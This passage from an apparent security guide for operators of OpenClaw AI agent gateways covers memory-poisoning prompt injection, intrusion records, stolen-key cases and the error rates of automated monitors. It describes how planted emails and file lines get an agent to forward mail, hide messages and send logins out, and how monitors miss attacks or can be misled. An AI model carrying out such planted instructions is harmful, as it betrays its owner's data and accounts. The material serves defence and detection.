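Direct attacks by email failed. The model, ChatGPT 5.4, often flagged the messages to the user as suspicious, but the agent also copied some of their contents into its daily notes without the warnings. Over several days, Walsh sent more emails that repeated a false claim about who could be trusted. The claim eventually reached the files that OpenClaw loaded into every session, where it looked like something the agent had learned about its owner.

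After that, Walsh could give the agent orders by email. The agent changed its summary script to send new mail to the attacker as well, and changed its instructions to leave the attacker's messages out of the summaries. The user saw nothing unusual. Deleting the original emails had not removed the copies in the agent's memory, and correcting the memory would not have repaired the script.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* reports a similar delay in an academic demonstration. After a habit was planted in an OpenClaw agent's memory, a routine request in a new session triggered it, and the agent issued $867.97 in refunds.

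The OpenClaw project now documents defences against this route. OpenClaw does not promote the output of scheduled jobs, or text it has labelled as untrusted, to long-term memory. These rules are stronger than relying on a model to spot false claims, because a model can't check whether an unfamiliar address really belongs to its user. They still leave a gap, because OpenClaw marks the rest of a turn as untrusted after the agent reads a web page but not after it reads a local file, even one written by a stranger. The project says that its checks do not make OpenClaw immune to every such attack.

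An operator who finds a harmful action should therefore trace it back to the memory entry or script behind it, then to the daily note, and finally to the conversation where the text first appeared. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* says OpenClaw records the source session for memories it collects automatically, which can shorten the search.

OpenClaw keeps scheduled sessions in their usual place for only a day, so in a case like Walsh's, the session in which the agent first read the email could become hard to find before the harm began. Frequent reviews of memory files can catch the planted sentence while its source still exists.

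### An invented log in which everything succeeds

The entries below are invented. They combine several records from one small business's gateway over four days. All times are in UTC, and every action succeeded.

| Line | Time | Record | Entry | Matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 08:00:00 | Health checks | Liveness 200, readiness 200 | No |
| 2 | Mon 09:41:12 | Transcript | Run `a17c`: operator asks the agent to remember the delivery details in a supplier's file | Yes |
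| 3 | Mon 09:41:20 | Transcript | Run `a17c`: `read` opens `downloads/supplier-terms.txt` | Yes |
| 4 | Mon 09:41:33 | Transcript | Run `a17c`: `edit` adds two lines to `MEMORY.md` | Yes |
| 5 | Mon 13:05:47 | Device list | New phone paired | No, once explained |
| 6 | Tue 03:00:41 | `DREAMS.md` | None added, one merged, none replaced | No |
| 7 | Wed 15:10:02 | Ledger | Run `c90e`: 64 `exec` calls in nine minutes | No, once explained |
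| 8 | Thu 08:00:00 | Health checks | Liveness 200, readiness 200 | No |
| 9 | Thu 10:22:05 | Transcript | Run `f3b8`: operator asks the agent to place the weekly order | Yes |
| 10 | Thu 10:22:14 | Transcript | Run `f3b8`: `read` opens `orders/week-49.csv` | No |
| 11 | Thu 10:22:21 | Transcript | Run `f3b8`: `read` opens `accounts/shop-login.txt` | Yes |
| 12 | Thu 10:22:40 | Transcript | Run `f3b8`: `exec` runs `send-order.sh` with a supplier's email address | Yes |
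| 13 | Thu 10:22:58 | Ledger | Run `f3b8`: reply to the operator delivered on Telegram | No |
| 14 | Thu 10:23:00 | Health checks | Liveness 200, readiness 200 | No |

The new phone and the burst of commands differ most from the baseline, but both turn out to be harmless. The operator has the phone in hand and remembers pairing it. Wednesday's transcript shows that a colleague asked the agent to run a set of software tests.

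Thursday's order looks more ordinary. The agent places one every week and always reads the shop's login, which it needs to sign in to the shop's website. But this time it emailed a supplier after reading the login, which it had never done in earlier weeks. Nothing in Thursday's request explains the change, so the operator looks further back and finds the two lines that the agent added to memory on Monday. One contains the delivery details. The other is a note that the supplier needs the shop login by email with every order.

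The operator had asked only for the delivery details. The second line came from the supplier's file, which the agent read from the local disk, so OpenClaw did not mark the turn as untrusted. The line was in the model's context on Thursday.

The ledger alone would not have revealed the email from Thursday's run, because the script sent it without using OpenClaw's delivery system. The ledger would list only two file reads, a command and a reply to the operator.

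The transcript contains the command but not the email, so the operator can't yet tell whether the email included the login. The sent-mail folder may show that. The gateway's records also don't show who wrote the line in the supplier's file. It could have been an attacker or a well-meaning supplier with poor security habits. Only the shop's own records can show whether anyone has used the login since. The operator doesn't need to resolve any of this before changing the shop's password.

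### A review routine for one person

How often to review each record depends on how long the gateway keeps it. Someone has to read the log files daily or copy them elsewhere. The ledger keeps entries for 30 days, so a weekly review is enough even if the operator misses one or two. Before starting, the operator should raise `cron.sessionRetention` to at least eight days so that a full week of scheduled runs is still available at each review.

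A script on another machine can collect the lists and display only the differences from the baseline. The daily review should then take about ten minutes:

1. Confirm that yesterday's records reached the separate account.
2. Look at new or pending devices, and at connections from unfamiliar addresses.
3. Read the changes to settings, scheduled jobs, instruction files and memory files.
4. List blocked tool calls, new recipients and runs outside normal hours.
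5. Write one line on anything unusual and what explained it.

The weekly review takes about 45 minutes:

1. Compare the files of plugins, skills, hooks and job scripts with their saved hashes.
2. Read `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md` in full, because a line that looked harmless on Monday may look different beside one from Thursday.
3. Read about five transcripts in which the agent handled outside text and then opened a secret, ran a command or wrote to someone.
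4. Read one more transcript at random, mainly to stay familiar with normal work. At 100 runs a day, a random choice has only a 1 in 700 chance of landing on a particular bad run.
5. Compare token use with the provider's bill.
6. Add explained changes to the baseline, and give each unexplained one a date by which to resolve it.

If the daily review regularly takes more than ten minutes, the operator should shorten the checklist rather than skip days. The operator can drop new websites first, since harmless ones appear all the time. Devices, settings, jobs and memory files should stay on the list, because they rarely change and an intruder can use any of them to regain access.

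## Checking the host, the network and the provider's bill

An operator can review every device, job and memory file on a gateway and still miss an intruder who works outside it. The gateway's records don't show programs started through a remote login to the host, or calls made elsewhere with a stolen provider key. Records from the host, the network and the model provider can expose this activity.

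An intruder with administrator rights on the host can change the host's process and file records. Records from a router, a cloud account or a model provider are harder to tamper with because they are stored elsewhere. An intruder who controls only the gateway's own operating-system account normally can't edit records that belong to the administrator, which is a good reason not to run the gateway as administrator.

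### Parent and child processes

Every process has a parent, the process that started it. On Linux, `ps -eo pid,ppid,lstart,args --forest` displays the running processes as a tree with their start times. It misses processes that have already ended, which include most of an agent's commands. The Linux audit system can record each program as it starts, with its parent and its full command:

`auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S execve -k agent-exec`

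An administrator has to run this command, and the rule lasts only until the next restart unless the administrator also saves it in the audit configuration. Commands can contain passwords, so these records need the same protection as transcripts.

A sudden command shell, the warning sign that Wiz recommends watching for, is routine on an OpenClaw gateway, because its `exec` tool runs commands that way. The operator therefore has to look at what each shell does and whether it matches a tool call. This invented example shows two shells with the same parent:

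```
openclaw gateway
  sh -c "git log --oneline -n 5"     ran for 0.1 s, matches an exec row
  sh -i, input from 203.0.113.7      running for 40 min, no matching row
```

The second is a reverse shell, which lets someone at a remote address type commands on the host. Very few harmless programs take commands from an unknown outside address. The missing ledger row would be weak evidence on its own, because plugins, hooks and job scripts also start programs without one.

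Process records are less useful for detecting prompt injection. In the GitHub example, the command that reads the developer's Amazon credentials has the gateway as its parent and a matching ledger row, like any legitimate command. The process record still preserves the command's text, which helps if the transcript is gone.

### Outbound connections and DNS lookups

The Linux command `ss -tnp` lists current network connections and, when an administrator runs it, the program behind each one. To see past connections, the operator needs firewall logs or a cloud provider's flow logs, which typically record the time, address, port and amount of data. DNS lookups translate website names into network addresses, so a log of them adds the names.

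Network records can show a cryptocurrency miner contacting its pool, malware downloading more code, or a large upload to an unfamiliar server. They rarely show what the traffic contained, because most of it is encrypted. DNS logs also omit connections made directly to an IP address.

New websites are routine for an agent that reads the web, so the operator should look at three other details of a connection:

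- **The program.** A connection from the agent's web reader is expected, but one from an unfamiliar program in a temporary folder is not.
- **The timing.** A connection with no tool call or scheduled job near it needs another explanation.
- **The pattern.** Reading a page usually takes seconds, while a miner may contact the same pool for hours. Chat channels also stay connected for hours, so the operator should list their addresses first.

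A large upload can be a legitimate backup or code release. Stolen data can also look like normal traffic if the agent sends it through a service it already uses, such as GitHub or email.

### File-integrity checks

The hash comparison in the weekly review covers plugins, skills, hooks and job scripts. A fuller file-integrity check should also cover the gateway's program files and the places where an intruder could leave a way back into the host. These include `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` (the list of keys accepted for remote login), shell startup files, system services and the operating system's own scheduled tasks. OpenClaw's list of automations doesn't include those tasks.

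The transcript database changes with every message, and a coding agent may edit hundreds of project files in a day. A check for changed files should leave out those locations, or the operator will stop reading its reports. An agent may also add a system service because its user asked it to install software, in which case the transcript should contain the request.

File checks can't find malware that runs only in memory, like the miner in the Wiz honeypot study. They also miss copying, because reading `auth-profiles.json` doesn't change its hash. The Linux audit system can record each time a program opens that file. The gateway opens it legitimately, so the operator should look for any other program that does.

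### Cloud audit logs

A cloud provider's audit log, such as Amazon's CloudTrail, records the requests that people and programs make to a cloud account. The log matters to gateway operators because a stolen cloud key may also give access to models through Amazon Bedrock, which accepts ordinary Amazon credentials. An intruder on the gateway's host can't edit the log unless the stolen credentials allow changes to logging.

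Thieves test keys before they use or sell them. A post by O RLY CYBER (2026) summarises Datadog's research on the calls used in these tests. The last column below is a judgement about innocent uses.

| Call | What a thief learns | Who else might make it |
|---|---|---|
| `GetCallerIdentity` | Whether the key works and whose it is | Deployment scripts |
| `ListFoundationModels` and `ListInferenceProfiles`, in several regions | Which models the account offers | AI tools that build a menu of models |
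| `Converse`, with a tiny prompt capped at four tokens | Whether a model will answer | A model gateway's health checks |
| `GetCredits` | How much credit the account holds | Finance staff and cost-tracking tools |

A test this small would be hard to notice in a monthly bill, but CloudTrail can record it. Each call has innocent uses, so the operator should look for the whole sequence, especially from an unfamiliar address or a key that normally does something else. According to Mooney's *Abusing AI infrastructure*, researchers have used CloudTrail to spot unusual parameters in such calls. Google Cloud has comparable alerts for AI services, including one for activity from a new geographic area and another for activity from a dormant service account. These alerts can also have innocent causes, such as a colleague working on holiday or a job that runs once a year.

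Call speed is a poor way to tell an attacker from a legitimate agent. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* follows an AI-run intrusion through 16 days of CloudTrail records, eight identities and four accounts. At one point the intruder made 56 calls in 141 milliseconds. No person types that fast, but a legitimate agent running a script might make calls at a similar rate.

CloudTrail records who called a Bedrock model but not the prompt. Bedrock can save prompts and replies separately, but only if the operator has turned that on. Calls made with a key bought directly from another model provider don't appear in CloudTrail.

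### The server named LiteLLM-Proxy

On 12 June 2026, the security company Darktrace detected cryptocurrency mining on a customer's Amazon server named LiteLLM-Proxy. The server appeared to run LiteLLM and had permission to use Bedrock. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reproduces Darktrace's report, which gives the events in this order:

1. The server accepted SSH connections (remote logins) from anywhere on the internet. Outside addresses made many short connections, mostly from one source, which suggested that someone was guessing passwords.
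2. The server downloaded 3.42 MB over an unencrypted connection from an address that appeared to host XMRig, a common mining program.
3. A few minutes later, it connected to a mining pool over port 443, the port for ordinary encrypted web traffic, and kept reconnecting.
4. Darktrace's software raised an alert. Its analysts reviewed the activity and told the customer, and the server was later shut down.

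The mining traffic exposed the attack because the server repeatedly contacted a known mining address and had no history of similar activity. A single encrypted connection on port 443 would have been weak evidence.

The next day, Darktrace saw suspicious calls from a separate user in the Amazon environment. Someone at an IP address in Vietnam used that user's account to check how much email it could send, a call the user had not made for at least three months. Attempts to list and use Bedrock models failed. Someone also tried to create a user with a meaningless name, possibly to keep access.

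Darktrace could not establish how the attacker got in. The summary that KBI.Media posted with the report describes a successful password-guessing attack, but Darktrace calls SSH only a plausible route. It found no evidence that the attacker had used a publicly known LiteLLM flaw. Other records might have answered the remaining questions:

| Open question | Record that might have answered it |
|---|---|
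| Did any SSH login succeed? | The host's login log |
| How did the miner start, and did it come through SSH? | Process records with parents |
| Were the two days' events connected? | A record of where the second user's key was stored and who had read it |

The case is limited evidence for behavioural analysis. The mining address was already known, so a simple blocklist might have caught the traffic too, and the alert Darktrace describes came after the miner had started. Darktrace sells the product that raised the alert and presents the case as a success for behavioural analysis.

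In SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), Sean Malone of the security company BeyondTrust says that attacks like this date back to at least 2018 and that this one matters only because a gateway holds so many credentials and permissions. An intruder who used this server's Bedrock access without mining cryptocurrency would have been much harder to find on the network, because the server normally connected to Bedrock.

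### Provider usage records and the METR theft

An operator looking for a stolen model key should check the provider's usage records for each key. In a forum post titled *Urgent*, a developer who normally spent about $3 a month on Google's Gemini models reported a charge of $4,897 for 1–20 June 2026. One key had made about 1.65 million requests in under two days, while all the others together had made fewer than 700. The breakdown showed which key to investigate, but a faulty program that kept repeating its requests could produce the same figures.

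A large legitimate workload can hide a theft for weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had a provider key stolen in March 2026. According to METR (2026), a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A flaw in the AI-written app disabled the login check and exposed the server to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its key and received it, then added an SSH key to the server to keep access. Over three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000.

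METR discovered the theft when it recognised that a large increase in model use did not come from its evaluations, and it traced the activity to the server. METR says the discovery was delayed because its staff were used to heavy usage and odd error messages, and because its dashboard did not show all users when the provider was limiting requests. The model's developer had also supplied the credits for free, so spending had no natural limit and METR could not set one for the key.

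The theft averaged about $29,000 a day, which would be obvious on the bill for almost any personal gateway. At METR, recognizing that the total was wrong required knowing which evaluations were running. A file-integrity check might have caught the intrusion sooner, because the attacker added an SSH key to a file that rarely changes.

Thieves can also run up large charges before anyone sees a bill. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which resellers began using exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. Tom's Hardware describes a business that usually spent $180 a month on Gemini and was charged $82,314 in 48 hours, or about $180 every six minutes.

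A weekly comparison with the bill is too slow to limit such losses. The operator should also set a spending alert for each key, perhaps at twice the highest normal daily amount, and a hard limit if the provider offers one. IT Brief New Zealand notes that customers need to keep their contact lists accurate, because an alert sent to a former colleague may go unread. An alert can have an innocent cause, such as an agent that gets stuck and retries a long task overnight.

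### Reconciling 1.24 million tokens with 3.90 million

Suppose a gateway in Los Angeles records 1.24 million tokens for Saturday 28 November, and the provider bills 3.90 million for the same date. The difference of 2.66 million could be due to theft or to several ordinary causes. The operator should compare tokens rather than dollars, because providers charge different prices for different kinds of token.

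The provider counts days in UTC, so its Saturday ran from 16:00 on Friday to 16:00 on Saturday in Los Angeles, and people were still working when it began. When the operator counts the gateway's tokens for those same 24 hours, the total rises to 1.42 million.

**Caching.** A provider can store the beginning of a long conversation and reuse it, usually at a lower price. Some providers report these cached tokens separately, so a gateway may leave them out of its main total. Here the gateway separately counted 940,000 cached tokens. The operator should use that count rather than the provider's, which could include a thief's cached tokens and hide part of the theft.

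**Retries.** If a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the gateway may send the request again and count only the successful attempt, while the provider bills for both. The log contains nine such requests, averaging 20,000 tokens, or 180,000 in total. This total should exclude requests the provider refused outright, since providers don't normally charge for those. This step works only if the operator has kept a copy of that day's log.

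**Other applications.** A colleague's invoice script uses the same key, and its log shows 310,000 tokens. The operator should ask everyone who has ever had the key which programs they used it in, since people forget about test programs.

| Step | Tokens explained | Difference remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2.66 million |
| Same 24 hours | 0.18 million | 2.48 million |
| Cached tokens | 0.94 million | 1.54 million |
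| Retries | 0.18 million | 1.36 million |
| Invoice script | 0.31 million | 1.05 million |

The remaining 1.05 million tokens are 27% of the bill. The operator checks the provider's hourly figures and finds that nearly all of these tokens were recorded between 02:00 and 05:00 Los Angeles time, for a model that neither the gateway nor the script uses, so a counting error is unlikely.

The bill still doesn't show where the calls came from. Someone could have used the key on another machine, or an intruder on the gateway's host could have used it to call the provider directly, bypassing the gateway. The firewall's records can help distinguish the two cases. If they show only the gateway's brief hourly job contacting the provider during those three hours, someone probably used the key elsewhere. If they show steady traffic from the host to the provider, the operator should look for the program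 responsible. Some providers also record the caller's address, which would show the source more directly.

The operator can replace the key as soon as theft looks likely, without waiting to explain every token.

A model gateway such as LiteLLM, placed between OpenClaw and the provider, gives the operator a third total to compare. If LiteLLM's total matches the provider's but is much higher than OpenClaw's, someone else may be using a key that LiteLLM issued. If the provider's total is much higher than LiteLLM's, the provider key itself may have leaked. These comparisons are easier when each application has its own key, because no other application should be adding to that key's usage.

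Small differences will remain even on a healthy gateway. The operator should do the same calculation for a few ordinary days to learn their usual size. If 2% of a daily bill of 3.90 million tokens normally goes unexplained, a thief could use about 78,000 tokens a day without standing out.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a working key that gives access to nothing useful and that nobody has a reason to use. The operator leaves it where an intruder would look and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it.

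On Amazon, for example, the operator can create a user with no permissions and add its key to `~/.aws/credentials` under a name such as `backup-admin`. A thief can still test the key with `GetCallerIdentity`, which needs no permissions, and CloudTrail records the call. The thieves in hrbrmstr's experiment tried stolen keys within ten seconds, so an alarm could arrive within minutes of a theft, once CloudTrail delivers the record.

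A decoy key should cause far fewer false alarms than a rule about new websites or shell commands, but it will cause some. An agent asked to find out which Amazon accounts are still active might try every key in the file, and some security scanners test any key they find. To identify these cases, the operator can check what the agent's transcript and the scanner's schedule show at the minute of the alarm. An agent that only reads the file, as in an ordinary file search, will not set off the alarm.

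Putting a different decoy key in each location helps the operator find the leak. One might be in the credentials file, another in a backup and a third in an old note in the agent's workspace. If someone uses the third, the operator knows that the intruder, or an agent under the intruder's control, could read the workspace.

The operator should keep the list of decoys off the host and send the alarm to an account that the gateway can't read. A thief could run up charges on a real model-provider key, so it makes a poor decoy unless the operator can set its spending limit to zero. Decoys don't catch an intruder who uses the gateway as it is or takes only the key they came for.

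### What a hosted platform collects

An operator who runs agents on a cloud company's platform may get some of this monitoring from the company. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service for agents on Agent Runtime, Google's hosting platform. The service doesn't cover an OpenClaw gateway on an operator's own machine, but its list of detectors is a useful guide to what that gateway's operator might collect. Most of the detectors are still in preview.

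| Evidence | Operator's own host | Google's service |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Any that the operator chooses to record | Reverse shells, unexpected shells, attack tools and searches for passwords, among others |
| Scripts | Copies that the operator saves | A model reads Bash and Python scripts and flags malicious ones |
| Network | Connections and DNS lookups, if logged | Mining traffic, port scans and malicious web addresses in commands |
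| Files | Hashes of chosen files | Programs, libraries and skills that Google identifies as malicious |
| Cloud account | Audit logs that the operator reviews | Alerts for suspicious access, permissions and data exports |
| Model use | Gateway totals compared with the bill | No token comparison among the listed agent detectors |

The same ambiguity affects Google's service. When an agent fetches a token for its own cloud account, or appears to scan other machines' ports, the finding is low severity by default. Exporting company data from BigQuery to an outside organisation is high severity. In an older version of the overview, repeated permission denials are medium severity. An operator writing alerts for a private gateway could use a similar scale and reserve urgent messages for activity with few innocent explanations.

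The service's monitoring process collects events while the agent runs, but can take up to a minute to start. Google analyses the events in memory and stores nothing unless it reports a finding. This protects privacy, but if the detectors miss an attack, the operator can't review the process data later. Cloud audit logs are separate and may still be available.

The monitoring can also be off when it appears to be on. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Platform Threat Detection*, the service is on by default for an organisation, but it can't monitor any agent in a project that doesn't have the Container Threat Detection API enabled.

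Findings include the full command by default, and commands can contain secrets. Google lets operators leave the commands out, but an investigator may then not know a harmless file read from the theft of a password. Microsoft is also previewing agent protection in its Defender security product. Before relying on any hosted service, the operator should find out whether it saves the underlying events or only the alerts, and for how long.

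## Automatic detection and its error rates

Reading records by hand takes longer as a gateway gets busier, so an operator may want a detector, a program that picks out the runs worth reading. A detector can miss a harmful run or flag a harmless one. Its true-positive rate is the share of harmful runs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs it flags.

Most detectors use fixed rules, a statistical comparison with a baseline, a language model that reads the trace, or some mixture of these.

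### Fixed rules

A single-event rule checks one record against a set of conditions. It might raise an alarm whenever a command opens `~/.aws/credentials`. A sequence rule also takes account of earlier records from the same run. In the GitHub example, it could work like this:

1. The agent reads an issue written by a stranger, and the detector notes that outside text has entered the run.
2. The agent opens a file on the operator's list of secrets, and the detector notes that too.
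3. The agent sends data to an address that the operator hasn't approved. All three events have now happened in order, so the detector raises an alarm.

This rule needs transcripts or traces with content, because OpenClaw's audit ledger omits file names and addresses.

Shah and Kathrotia put the overhead of rule-based checks in microseconds, with no model fees. The operator can also see exactly why a rule fired. But a rule misses any harmful action that its author didn't foresee, and an attacker can disguise a command so that it no longer matches.

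Incomplete logs make rules even less effective. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers replayed existing agent logs through a rule checker. The logs never included timestamps and rarely included approvals, so rules about earlier events could do little more than flag risky types of action.

Sequence rules can also match ordinary work. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector whose developers first measured false alarms on attacked sessions that ended without a theft. They then tried it on harmless sessions, in which agents looked up facts such as meeting times and emailed a status report. It flagged every harmless session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending the email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro normally consult memory first, so an operator who switched to one of them could get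 many more false alarms even if the threat stayed the same.

### Statistical comparison with a baseline

The simplest statistical detector tracks a quantity, such as tool calls per day, and raises an alarm when a day's count is too far from the average. It measures that distance in standard deviations, which reflect how much the count usually varies. If a gateway averages 412 tool calls a day with a standard deviation of 60, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off above 592 calls. It would catch an intruder who made several hundred extra calls in a day, but would miss a theft that took only three calls.

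Automatically tracking quantities from logs and telemetry takes few resources, but each added quantity brings more false alarms. If an operator tracks 20 unrelated quantities and each raises a false alarm on one day in 100, about 18% of days will have at least one false alarm.

A baseline can also describe the order in which an agent uses its tools. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, built a detector that learns this order from tool calls recorded at a gateway:

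1. It sorts the tools into levels according to which ones normally come first.
2. It uses these levels to split past runs into short, recurring sequences.
3. A language model summarises when each sequence normally occurs. For a medical agent, a report of knee pain might come before a referral to orthopaedics.
4. The detector checks whether each new run follows a known order and, if so, whether the usual conditions hold. It flags a run that fails either check.

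The researchers tested it on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, it caught 96.3% of the abnormal clinic runs, and 96.7% of its alarms were correct. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B, it caught 93.3%, but only 72.2% of its alarms were correct. In a technology company's internal attack exercise, it caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences.

The company's agent followed the same five stages each time. But a personal gateway may receive a new kind of request every week, so an unfamiliar order of tool calls often reflects a new task. This method is therefore better suited to scheduled jobs than to open-ended chat.

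New tools can also change which detector performs best. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested trained detectors on runs with unfamiliar tools. When fewer than about half of the tool calls used a tool from the training data, the detectors' ranking reversed from their ranking on familiar tools. Hiding some tool information during training largely removed the reversal.

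### A language model that reads the trace

A model-based detector uses a language model to check whether a record of the agent's actions fits the user's request. In the GitHub example, the model could flag the theft because it doesn't serve the request, even if no rule mentions the credentials file.

A language model that reviews traces can catch harmful actions that nobody predicted, but each review takes time and tokens and may send private content to another provider. Text planted in the trace may also mislead the model.

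Models differ greatly in how they balance missed cases against false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, half of them harmless. Models that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Asking models to quote evidence reduced the number of safety violations they missed but sharply increased false alarms. Extra training helped mainly with the kind of misbehaviour it covered. Training one small model on insecure code cut its miss rate for such code from 59% to zero, but the trained model missed 86% of programs that exploited loopholes in their task.

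Long records also make detection harder. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues artificially lengthened records of a simulated bank-transfer task. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless runs higher suspicion scores on average than malicious ones. An operator should therefore give the monitor one run at a time instead of a month-long chat.

Models also have trouble judging what a user has authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, because these could mislead it. A fast filter flags doubtful actions for a slower review.

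On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%. At those rates, a gateway that makes 412 tool calls a day would produce about 35 false alarms a day with the filter alone and about 1.6 with both stages. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

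### Using rules to choose what the model reads

An operator can save tokens by having rules select the actions that a model reviews. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested this design on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a public benchmark of simulated office tasks.

The system checks each action against single-event and sequence rules before the action runs. If a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the task, the recent trace and the reason for the match, then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. In live use, it would then block the action and stop the agent.

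The researchers didn't write the rules by hand. They began with one broad rule that selected every action capable of changing something or sending information out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised the rules and its own review instructions over five rounds, using 80 training runs. The system kept a revision only if it raised this score:

`score = true-positive rate − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (token cost ÷ original token cost)`

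By the fifth round, the system caught 95.0% of unsafe training runs and falsely flagged 7.5% of safe ones, using 15,700 tokens a run instead of 34,300. The score was therefore 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.046, or 0.829.

The final test used 149 runs, 81 of them unsafe, on tasks that played no part in the tuning.

| Method | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | Model reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
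| Model reviews every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned rules select actions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules select actions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

Compared with reviewing everything, the tuned system used 69% fewer tokens and raised half as many false alarms, but it caught seven fewer of the 81 unsafe runs. The full review caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned system missed. In five of these, the rules never selected the relevant action for review. In the other five, the model reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

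The 5.9% false-positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only four false alarms in 68 safe runs. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. On a separate validation set, the same tuned system caught 78.0% of unsafe runs but flagged 24.2% of safe ones, or eight of 33. Five of those eight false alarms came from the rule that adds up suspicious verdicts. The higher rate depended on which safe runs happened to be in the set, not on unfamiliar tasks, since many of the validation tasks had also appeared in training.

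The reviewer's provider sometimes refused to process a trace, usually one with harmful content, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. Of the 59 unsafe runs that the tuned system caught, 14 were caught only because of a refusal. Without those 14, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%. An operator with a different provider might not get those detections.

The evaluation also included two simulated attacks on groups of agents, with ten attack runs and ten harmless runs for each. The tuned system caught every attack without a false alarm and used more than 80% fewer tokens than a full review. This is encouraging, but even a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless run in ten would have about a 12% chance of raising no false alarm in 20 harmless runs.

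### Why these results don't measure intrusion detection

Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change or delete the trace, but an intruder who controls the gateway could give the detector a harmless-looking trace.

The benchmark's unsafe runs also differ from a break-in. A run counts as unsafe when the agent completes a harmful action, either because someone asked for it or because the agent did a legitimate task carelessly. But a thief with a stolen gateway token might ask for a summary of last month's chats. The agent's actions would match the request, so a model comparing the two would probably not flag the run. The evidence would be the unfamiliar connection, which may not appear in the agent's trace.

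The benchmark also left out many unclear cases. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which an automatic outcome check and a model judge agreed, and excluded harmful actions that an agent attempted but didn't complete. An operator's own records will contain many such cases, and a detector may do worse on them.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

More than half of the test runs were unsafe, so 59 of the tuned system's 63 alarms, or 94%, were correct. On a real gateway, harmful runs are probably much rarer. Suppose there are 10 among 10,000. At the test rates, the detector would produce:

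- **True alarms:** 10 × 72.8% = about 7
- **False alarms:** 9,990 × 5.9% = about 589

About 7 of the 596 alarms (1.2%) would be real. The detector is as accurate as it was in the test, but harmless runs outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless runs produces most of the alarms.

The general formula is:

`share of alarms that are real = pT ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F)`

Here *p* is the share of runs that are harmful, *T* is the true-positive rate and *F* is the false-positive rate. About 11% of alarms are real if one run in 100 is harmful, but only about 0.1% are if one in 10,000 is.

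Reviewing every action with the model would find about one more harmful run among the 10,000 but increase false alarms to 1,179. At the validation set's rates, the tuned system would raise about 2,418 false alarms. Half of its alarms would be real only if its false-positive rate were about 0.07%, some 80 times lower than in the test.

At 100 runs a day, 10,000 runs take 100 days. The operator would get about six alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each would take an hour a day and find one harmful run every two weeks. That might be worthwhile for a company whose agent can move money, but few people would keep doing it for a personal gateway.

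### Reducing the workload

The operator can limit the detector to runs in which the agent both read outside text and used a tool that could cause harm. Suppose this leaves 1,500 runs, including nine of the ten harmful ones. At the same error rates, the detector would find 6.6 harmful runs on average and raise 88 false alarms, so about 7% of alarms would be real. It would have no chance of finding the tenth harmful run, which falls outside this group. The false-positive rate may also be higher in this group, because its harmless runs look more like attacks.

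The operator can also require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. Suppose a second detector, based on the firewall's records, flags 80% of harmful runs and 5% of harmless ones. If the two detectors' errors are independent, requiring both would leave 5.8 true alarms and 29 false ones, so about one alarm in six would be real.

It matters a great deal whether the two detectors' errors are independent. If the firewall also flagged half of the runs that the first detector wrongly flagged, about 295 false alarms would remain. Two models reading the same transcript are likely to make the same mistakes, so a record from another system is a better second signal. Raising an alarm when either detector fires would catch more attacks, about 9.5 of the ten, but would produce 1,059 false alarms.

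**Ranking alarms.** An operator who can read only 200 of the 596 alarms should start with the most suspicious. In random order, the first 200 would include only two or three of the seven real ones. A good ranking could put nearly all seven in the first 200, but the verdicts in the Zhang study are too coarse to produce one. Runs flagged without relying on accumulated suspicion would account for about 6.3 true alarms and 440 false ones, so reading them first would help only slightly. It may be more useful to rank runs by possible damage, so that a run that read a production password comes before one that read a public web page.

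### Comparing published results

The published rates come from different tests, and the table shows how much those tests differ.

| Evaluation | Harmful cases | Unit | Harmful share of test | Caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, tuned rules | Completed unsafe actions in office tasks | Run | 54% | 72.8% | 5.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, clinic agent with DeepSeek-V3 | Tool calls in an abnormal order or context | Run | About 50% | 96.3% | About 3.3% |
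| Anthropic, both stages | Actions beyond the user's wishes | Tool call | Separate sets | 83% | 0.4% |

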